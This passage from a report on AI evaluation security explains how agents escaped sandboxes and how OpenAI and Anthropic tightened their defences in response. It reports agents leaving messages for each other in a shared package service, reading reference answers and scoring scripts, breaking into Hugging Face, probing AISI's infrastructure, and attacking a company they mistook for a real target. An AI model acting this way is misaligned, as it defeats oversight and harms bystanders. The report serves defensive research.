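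titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, disputed the apple example in 2023. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly move toward each other, because a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than the other apple attracts it. The video therefore looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. It fits other explanations just as well, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or ground that pulls on everything above it. More frames help less and less because each one mostly repeats the last. To separate gravity from its rivals, physicists needed equipment built for the purpose. The pictures that illustrate titotal's article were computer-generated, and the software behind them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

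Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. A reasoner could list general relativity among many possibilities without having good reason to believe it, and titotal was mainly arguing against the stronger claim that the reasoner would find the theory fairly likely. The two also agree more than they seem to. If two explanations predict the same frames equally well, the frames have a likelihood ratio of 1, and no observer, however clever, can use them to choose between the explanations. Yudkowsky likewise writes that a bit carries no information about something it isn't correlated with.

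Yudkowsky's argument shows that limiting an agent to a small number of bits is not a safeguard alone, because people infer far less from data than is theoretically possible. It does not show that any actual system reasons well enough to approach that limit, and a story's author can make sure that the data contain something to find. titotal's reply shows that some facts remain hidden from any reasoner without the right observations, but titotal also concedes that a real advanced AI would be much less constrained than one with two pictures.

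Readers of the story have tried a small version of the exercise. *Challenge* asks them to find the short program that produced an unexplained file, and says an earlier puzzle was "solved pretty quickly". The solvers had a large clue, because they knew that a short program existed.

Today's agents have two advantages over the webcam observer. They already know a great deal, so they often only have to choose among possibilities they have read about, as Opus 4.6 did with published benchmarks. They can also run experiments to distinguish between explanations. Designers therefore have good reason to assume that a few clues may be enough.

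Agents can also collect a lot of evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion, as the ExploitGym agents did about their scorer and Anthropic's research model did about the internet. A designer therefore cannot rely on an agent staying ignorant, or on it being right if it investigates.

### Defensive principles and their costs

Six measures would have closed or narrowed many of the leaks that agents have used:

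| Measure | Leak it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No writable service shared between runs | Agents found one another through entries in a shared cache | Each run needs its own copy or a read-only one, which slows set-up |
| Separate credentials for each run | One login connected many agents, and made it hard to tell which of them had used it | Staff have more accounts to issue and cancel |
| Minimal error detail | A grading service returned correct answers inside error reports | An honest agent finds its own mistakes more slowly |
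| Neutral names | Usernames, domain names and a game's identifier revealed who ran a test or which test it was | Staff find their own records harder to follow |
| Network access denied by default | Agents found published fixes and walkthroughs | Agents lose documentation and current software |
| Grading outside the sandbox | Agents read reference answers and scoring scripts | The evaluator has to copy out the work and set it up again for grading |

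Separate credentials and outside grading mostly add work for the evaluator and take nothing useful away from the agent, so there is little reason to skip them. Blocking the network and shortening error messages can make an agent worse at honest work, but a compromise is often possible. A grader can fully report errors in the agent's own code while hiding anything that comes from the grader, and a sandbox can include a saved copy of the documentation.

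Neutral names can also suggest a test. AISI warns that an empty environment is itself a sign of one, and a machine called "host-1" with a user called "user" similarly does not look like one that somebody works on. Ordinary names unconnected to the evaluator are probably better.

### Repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI set up its package service partly for safety, so that agents could install software without contacting public sites directly. The company describes its controls at the time as a balance between security and usefulness, since some tasks needed packages or a browser. The service then became the agents' main route to the internet.

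OpenAI's first repairs, in early July, dealt with the faults it knew about. It took the service offline, withdrew the shared login from new runs, and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. Rebuilding the service also erased the agents' message board. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages there. The repairs had closed particular paths but left agents with a service they could all write to. Lampson had warned that a rigorous way of finding every channel in even a moderately complex system was unlikely to exist.

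In the plan it published in August, OpenAI assumes that any single part may fail. Agents may connect only to approved destinations, and OpenAI is restricting indirect routes through shared services as well. High-risk runs get no internet access beyond a controlled service that stores web content. Their code runs in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, and regularly testing the barriers with its own models.

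The plan also relies heavily on monitoring. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that use tools. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident.

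Earlier warnings had not been enough. One team noticed the message board in late May. In June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym runs, but they advised that stopping the runs was unnecessary. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause a run unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI reports that these changes brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Several of the measures were still under development at that time.

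After its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now sets requirements for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, the sandbox must have no internet access and no outside connection except to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Testers must check this set-up before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

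Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for another way to finish a broken task. During the run, a monitor given the permitted scope must end the exercise and alert a person if the agent exceeds that scope. Anthropic follows the same practices internally.

Evaluators cannot rely on the agent to restrain itself. AISI says the attempt on its infrastructure might have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

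### Realistic tests and bystanders

Anthropic also requires each prompt to list the permitted targets, actions and network limits. This gives the agent more information about its situation, while most of the other measures give it less. The requirement addresses a drawback of realistic tests. An agent is less likely to recognise a realistic test, and its behaviour there is better evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, but the details that make a fictional company convincing also make it harder to distinguish from a real one. An obviously invented name might have kept Opus 4.7 from confusing its fictional target with a real company, but it would also have been a strong sign of a test.

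A clear list of targets resolves part of the conflict, because an agent can know what it may attack without knowing whether the setting is real. Companies give security professionals such lists when hiring them to test real systems, so a list does not reveal that a setting is artificial. Judging by Anthropic's replays with Opus 4.7, clear limits also influence an agent more than further evidence that a target is real does. An agent may still ignore a list, so the network should enforce the same limits.

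The right balance also depends on the purpose of the test. If evaluators want to measure hacking ability, it often doesn't matter much if the agent knows it is being tested, so they can state the boundaries plainly. If they want to know how an agent behaves when it thinks its actions have consequences, they need it to believe the setting is real. They can then simulate every tool result, as Petri does, so that the agent cannot reach a real person even if it believes it can.

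Evaluators should not make anyone's safety depend on hiding from the agent that it is being tested, or on the agent guessing correctly whether it is. Whether a run is a test is a yes-or-no fact, so even the noisy channel that carried 10.5 bits per hour could convey it well within an hour.

Tests that need both realism and the live internet are the hardest to make safe, because a wrong guess by the agent can then harm somebody. Anthropic does not rule them out for its unreleased models. It will first work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes outside its permitted scope.
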